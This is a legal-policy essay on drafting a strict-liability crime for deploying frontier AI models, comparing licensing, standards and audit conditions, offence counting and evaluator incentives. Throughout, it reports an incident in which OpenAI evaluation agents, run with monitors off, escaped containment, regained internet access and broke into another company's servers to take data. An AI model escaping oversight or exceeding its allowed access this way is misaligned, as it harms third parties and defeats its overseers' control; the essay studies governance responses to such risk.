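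Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet on sale would fall outside California's heavier duties. It would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act's large-developer rules, which apply only to companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A threshold based on spending alone would close this gap. Distillation leaves another gap, because a small model trained to imitate a frontier model may stay below 10^26 operations while keeping many of the larger model's abilities.

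A capability threshold would deal with both problems, because it would apply to any model that could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack. But it would bring back the problem with the 2024 model bill, under which a developer could break the law by honestly failing to find a dangerous ability. Capability therefore works better in the compliance condition, where a law could require a developer to run specified tests and respond to the results.

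There is also a case for regulating the company instead of the model. A developer's staff, security and release decisions affect all its models, and it cannot escape a company-wide rule by keeping one model just below the compute threshold. A company's size can also be easier to prove than a model's training compute. OpenAI describes the research model in the Hugging Face incident as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not establish that it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A prosecutor would need the training records to prove that, but could prove OpenAI's size from its accounts.

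A company test alone, though, is too broad for a crime. A large technology company might commit an offence by releasing a small translation tool without an audit. Combining the two tests, as the FRONTIER Act does, excludes both small firms and harmless products. A company can cross the Act's financial thresholds on the first day of any month, but the main duties of a large developer begin only 90 days later. A criminal statute would need a similar grace period.

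### What counts as deployment?

S.B. 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access that a developer gives a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, adds research to the exempt purposes.

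Launching a public chatbot is clearly deployment under this definition. So is selling access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, because those companies are third parties using it. In both cases the model stays on servers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can withdraw it if something goes wrong.

An open-weight release is different because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The words "modification" and "copying" plainly cover such a release, but no court order can bring the copies back. S.B. 53 lets a developer publish its safety report at the same time as it deploys the model. For open weights, a criminal statute should require the developer to meet the condition before release, while the authorities still have time to act.

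A developer might also sell access to a model for a year and then publish the weights. Safeguards that worked on the company's servers may then fail, because users can alter the model. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report if the change calls for a fresh risk assessment. A deployment offence could treat the first release of any model's weights as a new deployment, which would avoid argument over whether the change was substantial.

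Limited previews are harder to classify. A developer that gives 50 customers early access to do their ordinary work has made the model available to third parties for use, but if the access is mainly for finding faults, the evaluation exemption applies. Many previews do both, so the prosecutor would have to prove the company's "primary purpose", which brings a question about state of mind back into an offence meant to avoid one. It would be easier to base the exemption on checkable facts such as a written testing agreement, a limit on the number of testers and a ban on commercial use. Confidentiality alone should not exempt a preview. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer making a confidential deployment for security reasons may delay publishing its report, but must still send it to the government.

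Other people may modify a model after its release. Under S.B. 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so the law does not cover someone who slightly adjusts a downloaded model. S.B. 1047 would have drawn the line at 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. New York's law also excludes companies that merely host, license or build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

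Read literally, the words "no person shall deploy" would make Hugging Face guilty of deploying any non-compliant frontier model that another company uploaded to its platform. The offence should therefore apply to the model's developer, with a separate rule for anyone who modifies a model on a large scale.

### Does internal use count?

OpenAI did not deploy the research model under California's definition, because it ran the model itself and did not give third parties access. Hiring outside testers would not have counted as deployment either if the evaluation exemption applied, as it probably would have. A crime limited to public release would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face incident, however careless OpenAI had been.

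Legislators have recognised that internal use can be dangerous. S.B. 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring outside assessors to review internal use on an ongoing basis. Its registration rule forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. A criminal statute could cover internal use simply by including the word "operate".

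It would also cover much ordinary research. A developer has to run a model to train and test it, and an auditor has to run it to judge its safety. If Congress required a completed audit before anyone could run the model, nobody could complete the audit. Internal use therefore needs a separate, earlier condition on how the model is contained and monitored.

The condition should also leave developers free to test dangerous abilities. OpenAI ran the July evaluation with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public, to see what the models could do. When it later repeated the exercises using the instructions and software from its public chatbot, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. Requiring every public safeguard during testing could therefore hide the behaviour testers need to find. Monitoring interferes much less, since it mainly detects trouble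 and alerts someone who can stop the test.

S.B. 53 refers to a decision to use a model "extensively internally", but a developer could not be sure when its use became extensive. A clearer trigger would be giving a frontier model tools that let it act on computer systems. OpenAI has already adopted a similar trigger, requiring monitoring of the written reasoning of models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level during all training and evaluation with tools.

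If a comparable legal rule had existed in July, prosecution would have been straightforward, because OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors were not running on the evaluations involved. The prosecutor would not have had to show how the agents escaped or that anyone should have foreseen the escape.

### Four meanings of "unsafe"

The broadest option is a general danger test. New York's original RAISE bill would have barred large developers from deploying a model that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill relied on civil penalties, but in a criminal case the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt how likely a disaster had been and why the risk was unreasonable. The jury might also have to weigh the model's benefits, as the FRONTIER Act's assessors would when deciding whether a developer had reduced catastrophic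 risk enough.

An offence of deploying a model that poses an "unreasonable" risk would be strict liability in name only, because deciding whether a risk was unreasonable is much like deciding whether someone was negligent. A jury could convict a developer that tested thoroughly if it rejected the developer's conclusion, while a developer that did no testing would escape conviction if its model turned out to be harmless. The uncertain standard would also invite a constitutional challenge for vagueness.

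Even if it applied to internal use, a general danger test might not cover the Hugging Face incident. New York's bill addressed harm on the scale of a billion dollars in damage. A prosecutor would surely quote OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot", but a warning about what future models might do is weak evidence that this evaluation risked a catastrophe.

A second option is to define "unsafe" as breach of a compliance condition, such as holding a licence or passing an audit. The prosecutor must prove that the company deployed a covered model without meeting the condition. This catches developers who ignore the rules, but the condition is a crude measure of danger. A careful developer whose audit certificate arrives a day after launch is guilty, while a careless one with a valid certificate is not. In the Hugging Face incident, liability would depend on whether Congress had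 set a condition for internal testing.

Congress could instead make prosecutors prove that the model caused harm above a set threshold, as Slabe proposes. Without his defence of reasonable precautions, a developer's guilt would depend on whether its model happened to cause that harm, however careful or reckless the developer had been. By contrast, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met conditions that include publishing a safety protocol.

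The definition of harm would decide whether this offence covered the July attack. The agents broke into another company's servers and took data, so a low threshold would cover it. S.B. 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and excludes a fall in the value of shares. The law also treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable. That is reasonable for a reporting duty, but a prosecutor would find it hard to prove exactly when a developer lost control.

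The remaining option is to punish a developer for breaking its own published safety framework. California and Illinois already impose civil penalties for this. The prosecutor would compare what the developer promised with what it did. This would be easy if the developer had promised a particular test before every launch, but if it had promised "appropriate" precautions, the two sides would again have to argue about what was reasonable.

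Making it a crime for a developer to breach its own framework would be hardest on developers who make precise and demanding promises. A careless rival could stay within the law by promising very little, and lawyers would soon advise other companies to do the same. Minimum requirements, which the FRONTIER Act directs the Commerce Department to write, would reduce this problem. S.B. 53 also gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so a company could change what counted as criminal before the public knew about it.

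S.B. 53 requires a framework to address internal risks, so this offence could cover the Hugging Face incident without changing the definition of deployment. But guilt would depend on what OpenAI had promised about monitoring and isolating its evaluations. Another laboratory could allow the same attack and be innocent because its framework was vaguer.

Breach of a compliance condition is the best basis for the misdemeanour. Of the four options, only this one reliably lets a developer know on the day of launch whether it is committing the offence, without letting the developer write the rule. A careful company will sometimes be convicted over a missing document, which is unjust and a reason to keep the penalty low.

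### Who can commit the offence?

A company is a "person" in American law, so "no person shall deploy" covers both companies and individuals. Taken literally, it might cover even the engineer who types the command to launch a model. Under Dotterweich, courts would let prosecutors choose whom to charge among everyone with a responsible share in the violation. Congress could reduce that uncertainty in three ways.

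It could limit the offence to companies. This would spare junior staff, but the fine could then become the licence fee that Frankfurter feared.

The offence could name senior officers as a class. The Clean Water Act does this in 33 U.S.C. § 1319(c)(6), which includes "any responsible corporate officer" among the persons who can commit its crimes. A similar clause would remove any doubt that the Park doctrine applies to AI. However, the main water pollution crimes require at least negligence, so an AI offence with the same clause and no mental element would be harsher than those crimes. The clause also does not define who counts as responsible. At OpenAI, the candidates might have included the head of the research team running the evaluation, the security leader who let testing resume in July, and the chief executive. Each could have pointed to a decision that was someone else's to make.

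The third possibility is to make the company name an officer in advance. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to give the government a contact for inquiries, but that person might be a lawyer with no control over the models. A criminal statute should require the named officer to have the power to stop a launch or an internal test. Since the attack, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The law could require every large developer to decide who has these powers and file the person's name.

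Companies would be tempted to name someone expendable. To prevent this, Congress could make the chief executive the responsible officer whenever the company names nobody or names someone without real authority. The named officer would still need protection if colleagues hid a launch from them, and Park's defence of powerlessness would provide some. Naming one person in advance is fairer than choosing a defendant after a disaster, when prosecutors may be drawn to the most famous person. It also gives at least one executive a personal reason to ask whether the company has met the condition.

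### How many crimes is one deployment?

How a law counts violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. S.B. 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million "per violation" without specifying how to count violations. In Illinois, the limit rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, and BillTrack50 gives the same figures for New York's amended law. The FRONTIER Act counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation.

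Suppose a company offers an unaudited model to a million users for 30 days. It has committed one offence if offences are counted by model, 30 if they are counted by day, and a million if they are counted by user. Under the daily count, an officer of the company could in theory face 30 years in jail, even though the maximum for each offence is one year. Counting by day or by user would therefore allow severe total penalties, whereas courts accept strict criminal liability partly because the penalties are modest.

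Counting each day as a separate offence also works badly for open weights. If the violation ends when the developer takes down the download page, a developer that leaves the weights online for one day has committed one offence, even though thousands of people may keep copies. If the violation lasts as long as copies circulate, the developer can never end it.

For the Hugging Face incident, counting by model would give two offences, one for the research model and one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting by day would give 12, from 8 July, when agents had regained internet access, to 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the evaluations. Counting by agent could give about 1,200, although OpenAI made far fewer separate decisions.

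The simplest way to count offences is to charge one for each version of a model that a company deploys, or starts using internally, without meeting the condition. Congress would have to say when an update creates a new version, because developers change their models often. The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar question to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification". Daily penalties could remain in civil law, where they press a company to stop without adding to anyone's jail term.

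### Developers outside the United States

The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available "in interstate or foreign commerce". That definition plainly covers a foreign company that sells API access to American customers. But a company that publishes weights on a server abroad might argue that it has done nothing in the United States, even if Americans download them. American courts generally presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, so the offence should expressly cover any developer that makes a model available to people in the United States.

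Internal use needs a different rule, because nobody outside the company receives the model. If the offence applied only to computers in the United States, a US developer could move its riskiest tests to a data centre overseas. Congress could prevent this by covering American companies wherever they run their models. Applying the offence to a foreign company's internal research would be much harder to justify to other governments, unless the research caused damage in the United States.

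Even a well-drafted clause would have little force against a developer with no staff or assets in the United States. Other governments are unlikely to extradite an executive over a misdemeanour, and a fine would be hard to collect. For open-weight models, it would be more practical to regulate the American companies that host the download or rent out computers to run the model. Strict liability would be unfair to these companies, which did not train the model and may not know how much compute went into it. Congress could instead require them to stop offering a model once the government tells them that its developer has not complied, and punish only those that continue after the notice.

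## Should compliance depend on a licence or on safety standards?

Congress could have a government agency decide whether each frontier model is safe enough to license for release. It could instead publish safety standards and let each developer judge whether its model meets them, with a jury making the final decision. Or it could require a report from an independent evaluator.

| Condition | What the prosecutor proves | Who decides that the model is safe | When | Who bears the cost of a wrong decision |
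|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The company deployed the model without a valid licence | A government agency | Before release | The developer and its customers if the agency wrongly refuses, the public if it wrongly approves |
| Published standards | The company failed to meet a requirement | The developer, and later a jury | Mostly after release | The developer if it honestly misreads the standard, the public if the standard is too weak |
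| Independent audit | The company had no current evaluation | A private evaluator | Before release and at intervals afterwards | The developer if the evaluator is slow or too strict, the public if the evaluator is too lenient |

### Three crimes of operating without permission

Under a licensing offence, a court does not have to decide the hardest question, which is whether the product was dangerous. Section 331(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for example, makes it a crime for a company to ship a new drug across state lines without FDA approval. The prosecutor has to prove that the product counts as a new drug and that no approval was in force, but not that the drug was dangerous, because the FDA judges safety beforehand from the company's trial results. Liability is strict, and a first offence carries the same one-year maximum sentence as shipping contaminated food. The Act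 has a separate procedure for drugs still in clinical trials, and an AI licensing law would need one for models still in testing.

By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to run a nuclear reactor without a licence but makes it a crime only if the person does so "willfully", according to *Violation of specific sections*, the official text on govinfo. In American criminal law, the word usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Under another provision on govinfo, directors and employees of firms that build reactors or supply their parts are guilty only if they "knowingly and willfully" break the rules in a way that seriously weakens a basic component, or could have done so if undetected. For breaches that are not wilful, the government relies on civil penalties. The regulations in the eCFR, the online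 code of federal rules, authorise these penalties for breaches of the licensing sections and of a licence's terms, and do not mention wilfulness.

British financial law lies between the two. Nobody may carry on a regulated financial business in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Section 23 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* makes a breach a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or six months in a magistrates' court. Prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge or carelessness. But the accused can avoid conviction by showing that he "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. Company officers are also guilty if they consented to the breach, connived at it or let it happen through neglect (Assersohn, 2017).

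A licensing requirement therefore doesn't settle whether liability is strict, so Congress would have to specify that separately in the statute. These laws differ partly because of the length of the prison sentence, since a crime that carried ten years and required no guilty mind would be very hard to defend. They also differ partly because it can be unclear who needs a licence. Assersohn notes that whether a firm is carrying on a regulated activity can be a complex question that clients often take to specialist lawyers. A firm may take good advice and still turn out to have needed authorisation, so a due diligence defence is fair. A clear compute or spending threshold would make such mistakes rare, which weakens the case for copying the British defence.

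A crime of failing to register, based on the rule in the FRONTIER Act, would be almost as easy to prove. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer without a current disclosure statement would owe a civil penalty of $10,000 a day. But the statement lists only details such as owners, addresses and contacts, and the government does not approve it, so the crime would have almost nothing to do with safety.

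### The case against licensing

Some members of Congress still want a full licensing system. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, modelled on the federal licensing of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it could not yet be the basis for a criminal offence.

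The most practical objection to licensing is delay. The FDA aims to review an ordinary drug application in about ten months, and an AI agency that slow would be approving models that their developers had already replaced. Congress could set a short deadline, but it would also have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. An overworked agency would let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counted as approval, and developers would suffer for the agency's lack of staff if it counted as refusal. A fairer rule would let a developer ask a judge to order the agency to decide, but would not allow release in the meantime.

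Officials might also favour some companies over others. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. According to LawAI, the order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public entirely, which amounted to "a de facto licensing regime". The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The Pentagon had already banned Anthropic in February (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*), and much of the online commentary speculated about the administration's motives. The order may have been justified, but a sudden order against one company invites suspicion of favouritism.

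LawAI concludes that Congress urgently needs to write a proper framework. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal, none of which an improvised order guarantees. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would make its emergency powers the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Jayapal's proposal would increase the danger of favouritism, because Congress would approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more.

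Licensing could also lead to capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulator. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. Established companies can afford lawyers and testing teams, and they may welcome conditions that new rivals cannot meet. A high spending threshold answers much of this objection, since a rule that applies only after a developer has spent $1 billion does little to keep small firms out. But the threshold won't stop the largest companies from persuading the agency to treat them all leniently. An audit system has the same weakness if the evaluators depend on the industry for work.

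Will Duffield's objection to the 2024 model bill, that licensing is an unconstitutional prior restraint, is harder to assess. American courts are more suspicious of such restraints than of penalties imposed afterwards. In the best-known software case, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a graduate student named Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech, and it struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and left too little room for judicial review. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, but the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place. Lawyers still cite the panel's reasoning, although it is not binding precedent.

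Frontier models fit the precedent imperfectly. Nobody can read a model's weights to learn how it works the way programmers read source code, and selling access to a model on the company's own servers looks more like providing a service than publishing a text. A developer that wanted to publish open weights would have a stronger claim. The courts have not settled the matter, so a drafter should assume that some licensing decisions will face this challenge.

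The Supreme Court's rules on film censorship suggest how a licensing requirement could survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that a censor must decide quickly and go to court itself to justify a ban, and that the court must rule promptly. Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, comes close to this procedure because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act is further from it because the Commerce Secretary could stop a model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. During that time, courts could hear little except a claim that the Act itself was unconstitutional. The risk of an imminent catastrophe might justify such a power, but using the same procedure for every release would be much harder to justify.

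An audit requirement raises the same issue if it forbids release until an evaluator has reported. Safety standards are less likely to raise it, because a developer may release its model without permission and faces punishment only if it has broken a rule. However, the authorities may discover the breach too late.

### Are there standards to meet?

Safety standards are a good basis for a criminal offence when someone can measure compliance. Two laboratories counting the bacteria in a carton of milk, for example, will get much the same result. No equivalent measurement existed for frontier models at the end of 2026. The main standards list steps for developers to take but mostly let them decide how much danger is acceptable.

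The most detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. CSIS found that the chapter's core requirements match those of the American state laws. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges its models against them. A regulator can question that judgement in correspondence over several months, but a jury would struggle to decide whether the company had committed a crime.

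American standards are less demanding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how an organisation might identify and manage risks but sets no pass mark. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. According to CSIS, by mid-2026 it had agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These agreements show that a government body can get early access, but they don't set a result that a model must achieve.

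CAISI also has little legal authority. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that Congress has never formally authorised it. The draft Act would have done so and given CAISI $100 million a year for three years, but CAISI's guidelines and standards would still have been voluntary. Months earlier, the White House had told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and had favoured standards written by industry.

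Part of the difficulty is scientific, because a model's behaviour in a test depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and how long it has to work. When OpenAI repeated the July exercises with its public chatbot's set-up, it saw far fewer attacks. A standard that limited such attacks would therefore be meaningless unless it also specified the set-up, because a developer could otherwise choose one that produced few attacks. Anthropic describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a "young" discipline.

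The FRONTIER Act does not set a single test for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, private assessors would make that judgement, and each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a government licence. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about the same model. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this system, considers the flexibility a strength because competing assessors can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. That is a good argument for organising research and inspection this way, but varying methods are a poor basis for a conviction because the defendant would call an assessor who uses a different one.

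Congress could still make it a crime to skip particular steps, such as running a named test, keeping monitoring on whenever a model has tools, or reporting an incident within 72 hours. A company's records would usually show whether it had taken these steps. But a developer could take every step and still release a dangerous model, and the list would go out of date. For the next few years, such standards are more useful for internal testing, where a few precautions clearly matter, than as the only basis for judging a public release.

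### Auditors and evaluators

An audit condition would let Congress rely on expert judgement without asking a jury to repeat it. Congress would have to decide separately what the evaluator must find, and the existing laws and bills handle that question in ways that would not suit a criminal statute.

States have disagreed about whether to require outside evaluation. California's legislators added the requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. New York removed it from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in S.B. 315, which makes it the best American source for an audit condition already in law.

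Two other California bills dealt with evaluators. A.B. 1405, introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would not have shown that an auditor was competent. S.B. 813, from the same year, proposed private organisations that would certify models under state supervision. An early version would have given certified developers a defence in some civil lawsuits over injuries. A developer could have ignored the scheme and lost only that defence, whereas a criminal condition would make evaluation compulsory.

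The FRONTIER Act contains two kinds of review. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had "substantially complied" with their own safety frameworks. For the very largest developers, licensed assessors would also judge whether the frameworks are adequate, and would send a report to the government and the company simultaneously at least every six months.

Neither review would work as a criminal condition without changes. A developer breaks the FRONTIER Act by failing to hire an assessor or by withholding records, but not merely by receiving a bad report. The developer must describe how it will respond to the recommended corrections, but the bill does not itself forbid deployment until it has made them. The government can halt a model only when the risk of catastrophe is imminent. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies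 close gaps earlier. If a deployment offence required only "a current evaluation", a developer could comply by publishing a damning one. The statute should instead require a report in which the assessor finds no unresolved serious weakness.

A company-wide review every six or twelve months also may not cover a model released in between. Anthropic's framework has a similar gap, because outside evaluators would review the developer's periodic risk report, but the developer would write the document that accompanies each new model. A condition in a criminal offence should require a report on the specific version the company is about to deploy.

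The offence would also have to wait until there were enough assessors, because enforcing it earlier would punish developers for failing to hire assessors who were not available. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not need an assessor until a year after the department had licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the department used all its time, that would be about 18 months after enactment at the earliest. Anthropic accepts that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

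Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help to build new models, and would override only less strict state laws. Illinois could then keep its requirement if it was at least as strict as the federal one.

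Anthropic's draft would impose lighter requirements. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment, CNA reported. A judge could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

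That threshold limits the power to block a model but not the duty to have it evaluated, and a drafter should keep the two separate. If the crime were deploying a model that posed such a risk, a prosecutor would have to prove that a disaster on this scale had been imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no disclosed incident has caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, so such a crime might never have applied to anyone. A crime of deploying without an evaluation would apply however small the danger turned out to be.

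Anthropic's earlier framework is more useful here than the reported draft. It lists four failings that could justify action against a developer:

- the developer did not complete and publish the required evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

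Anthropic proposes fines and orders restricting deployment for these failings, not prosecution. Still, a missing evaluation would be a nearly ideal element of a strict-liability crime. An evaluator's finding of significant risk could also work, since the prosecutor would only have to produce the report. Whether the evaluator had enough time is a matter of opinion, so that question belongs in civil enforcement.

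### Who should pay the evaluator?

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let developers pay for their own evaluations, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Critics point out that an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic itself warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. The incentive could be unusually strong in this industry because there are only a handful of very large developers, so an evaluator that lost one client might lose a large part of its income.

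The usual reply is that an evaluator has more to lose by being lenient. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the government must revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. Officials could also order a new assessment at any time to check the findings. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes a yearly government report on whether evaluators remain independent, as a sign that legislators have remembered the lessons of finance.

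These safeguards are useful but mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. The bill also reduces the pressure on licensed assessors to be careful by protecting them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An injured person could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would accept unlimited liability for a disaster. But an assessor that is hard to sue and wants repeat business risks little by being slightly too lenient.

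Anthropic suggests better remedies in its framework, including payment from a common industry fund and random assignment of highly rated evaluators. Random assignment prevents a developer from rewarding an evaluator with more work. It would also protect careful developers from accusations of buying a favourable report. If a criminal conviction will depend on an evaluator's report, Congress should require both measures from the start.

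Developers also need protection, because under strict liability a slow or overcautious evaluator could make a planned launch a crime. The law should give the evaluator a deadline and let the developer appeal to the Commerce Department, which could appoint a second evaluator. With those additions, an audit is the most practical condition for the misdemeanour over the next few years. It does not depend on measurements that nobody can yet make, and it requires less of the government than a licensing system, under which officials would have to judge every model themselves.

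### When an approved model turns out to be dangerous

Suppose a developer gives the government everything it knows, gets a licence and releases a model on 1 March. On 1 June, outside researchers show that users can easily get the model to attack hospital computers. The developer confirms the problem two days later and keeps selling access while it works on a fix, though nobody has been hurt yet.

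Under a simple licensing offence, the developer is never guilty, because it had permission on the day of release and keeps it until the agency withdraws it. Even hiding the discovery would not make it guilty of deploying without a licence. The agency therefore needs the power to suspend a licence immediately, and the licence should require the developer to report serious new dangers. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule may not cover this case, because its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on theft of a model, actual harm, loss of control and deception by the model, and does not list a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused.

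Under a standards offence, liability depends on what the standard required. A developer is innocent if the standard required only certain tests before release and the developer ran them. But if the standard required it to ensure that its model could not help with serious cyberattacks, it has been guilty since 1 March, even though the model passed every known test and the government had approved it. That result would be hard to justify, because the developer could have avoided the offence only by never releasing the model.

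An audit offence works more gradually. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires an assessor to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. If the assessor decided this on 10 June, the report would be due by 17 June. The developer would have until 24 June to propose a repair, and the assessor until 1 July to judge the proposal. The developer's formal response would reach the government by 8 July. The model could lawfully stay on sale throughout unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

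For a criminal offence, Congress would have to specify when the old evaluation stopped being current. Ending it on 1 June would make the developer guilty before it had heard the news. A better rule would end it seven days after the developer received the new report, unless the assessor had confirmed a repair. A developer that kept the model on sale after that would be guilty, and it would know exactly when its protection had ended. Seven days is too long when the danger is imminent, which is the reason for having emergency orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a person who wilfully violates an emergency order faces up to ten years in prison.

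The assessor would not be guilty of the deployment offence, because it did not deploy the model. The FRONTIER Act forbids it from knowingly making a material misrepresentation but sets no fine, so the main sanction is losing its licence. General federal law against false statements might also apply. Officials who approved the model in good faith should face no criminal liability, or they would refuse difficult applications.

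The case for treating approval as a complete defence is that it is unfair for a government to prosecute a company for conduct it has told the company is lawful. The US Supreme Court applied this idea in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), in which prosecutors charged a company with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Court held that the company should have had the chance to show that the government's regulations had misled it into thinking it didn't need one. British law goes a little further for investment advertising, where a person accused of advertising unlawfully has a defence if he reasonably believed that an authorised firm had approved the advertisement.

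A court might not extend the American principle to a report from a private evaluator, who does not speak for the government. Congress should therefore state that a valid report on file protects the developer, as a licence would. The protection should apply only to the version and uses that the report covers, and should end when the developer learns that the report has lapsed. A developer that obtained the report by withholding test results should have no protection.

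Approval should not excuse other wrongs either. A company that ships a contaminated drug commits a separate offence under the 1938 Act, even if the drug was approved. If Congress also enacted Slabe's crime of failing to prevent serious harm, a favourable evaluation would be good evidence that the developer had taken reasonable precautions, but the jury could still consider what the company did after it learned of the danger. Approval should also not block civil claims, such as those by hospitals that lost their computer systems. Anthropic argues that obeying a federal safety law should not in itself give a developer immunity under state law.

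## Can a crime be tied to safety standards that keep changing?

Congress can make it a crime to break safety rules that officials rewrite from time to time, and has done so for more than a century. But developers must be able to find out what the rules require before they act, and Congress must limit what officials can put in them. If the wording is still unclear, a court may read it in the defendant's favour. Even a simple offence of deploying a model without an audit raises these problems, because somebody has to decide what auditors must check, and those checks will change as models change.

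### Fair notice when fault doesn't matter

The U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process makes a criminal law void if it is too vague. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court said a law is too vague if it fails to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so indefinite that it encourages arbitrary arrests and convictions.

The case concerned a Pennsylvania law that required doctors to take special care during an abortion if the fetus was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe" that it might be. The Court could not tell whether the doctor or a panel of experts had to find the reason sufficient, or how "may be viable" differed from "viable". Strict liability made the problem worse, because a doctor who misjudged viability in good faith could still face prosecution. The doctors who testified disagreed on what viability meant.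 One put it at a 5% chance of survival and two at 10%, while a fourth thought it misleading to focus on any figure.

The Court reasoned that, because experts were so divided, strict liability could deter doctors from acting on their best judgement. Part of the decision rested on a constitutional right to abortion that the Court withdrew in 2022, but its reasoning about vagueness and strict liability doesn't depend on that right. AI evaluators are similarly divided over how much danger is acceptable, so a strict-liability crime of deploying a model that poses an "unreasonable" risk would have the same defect.

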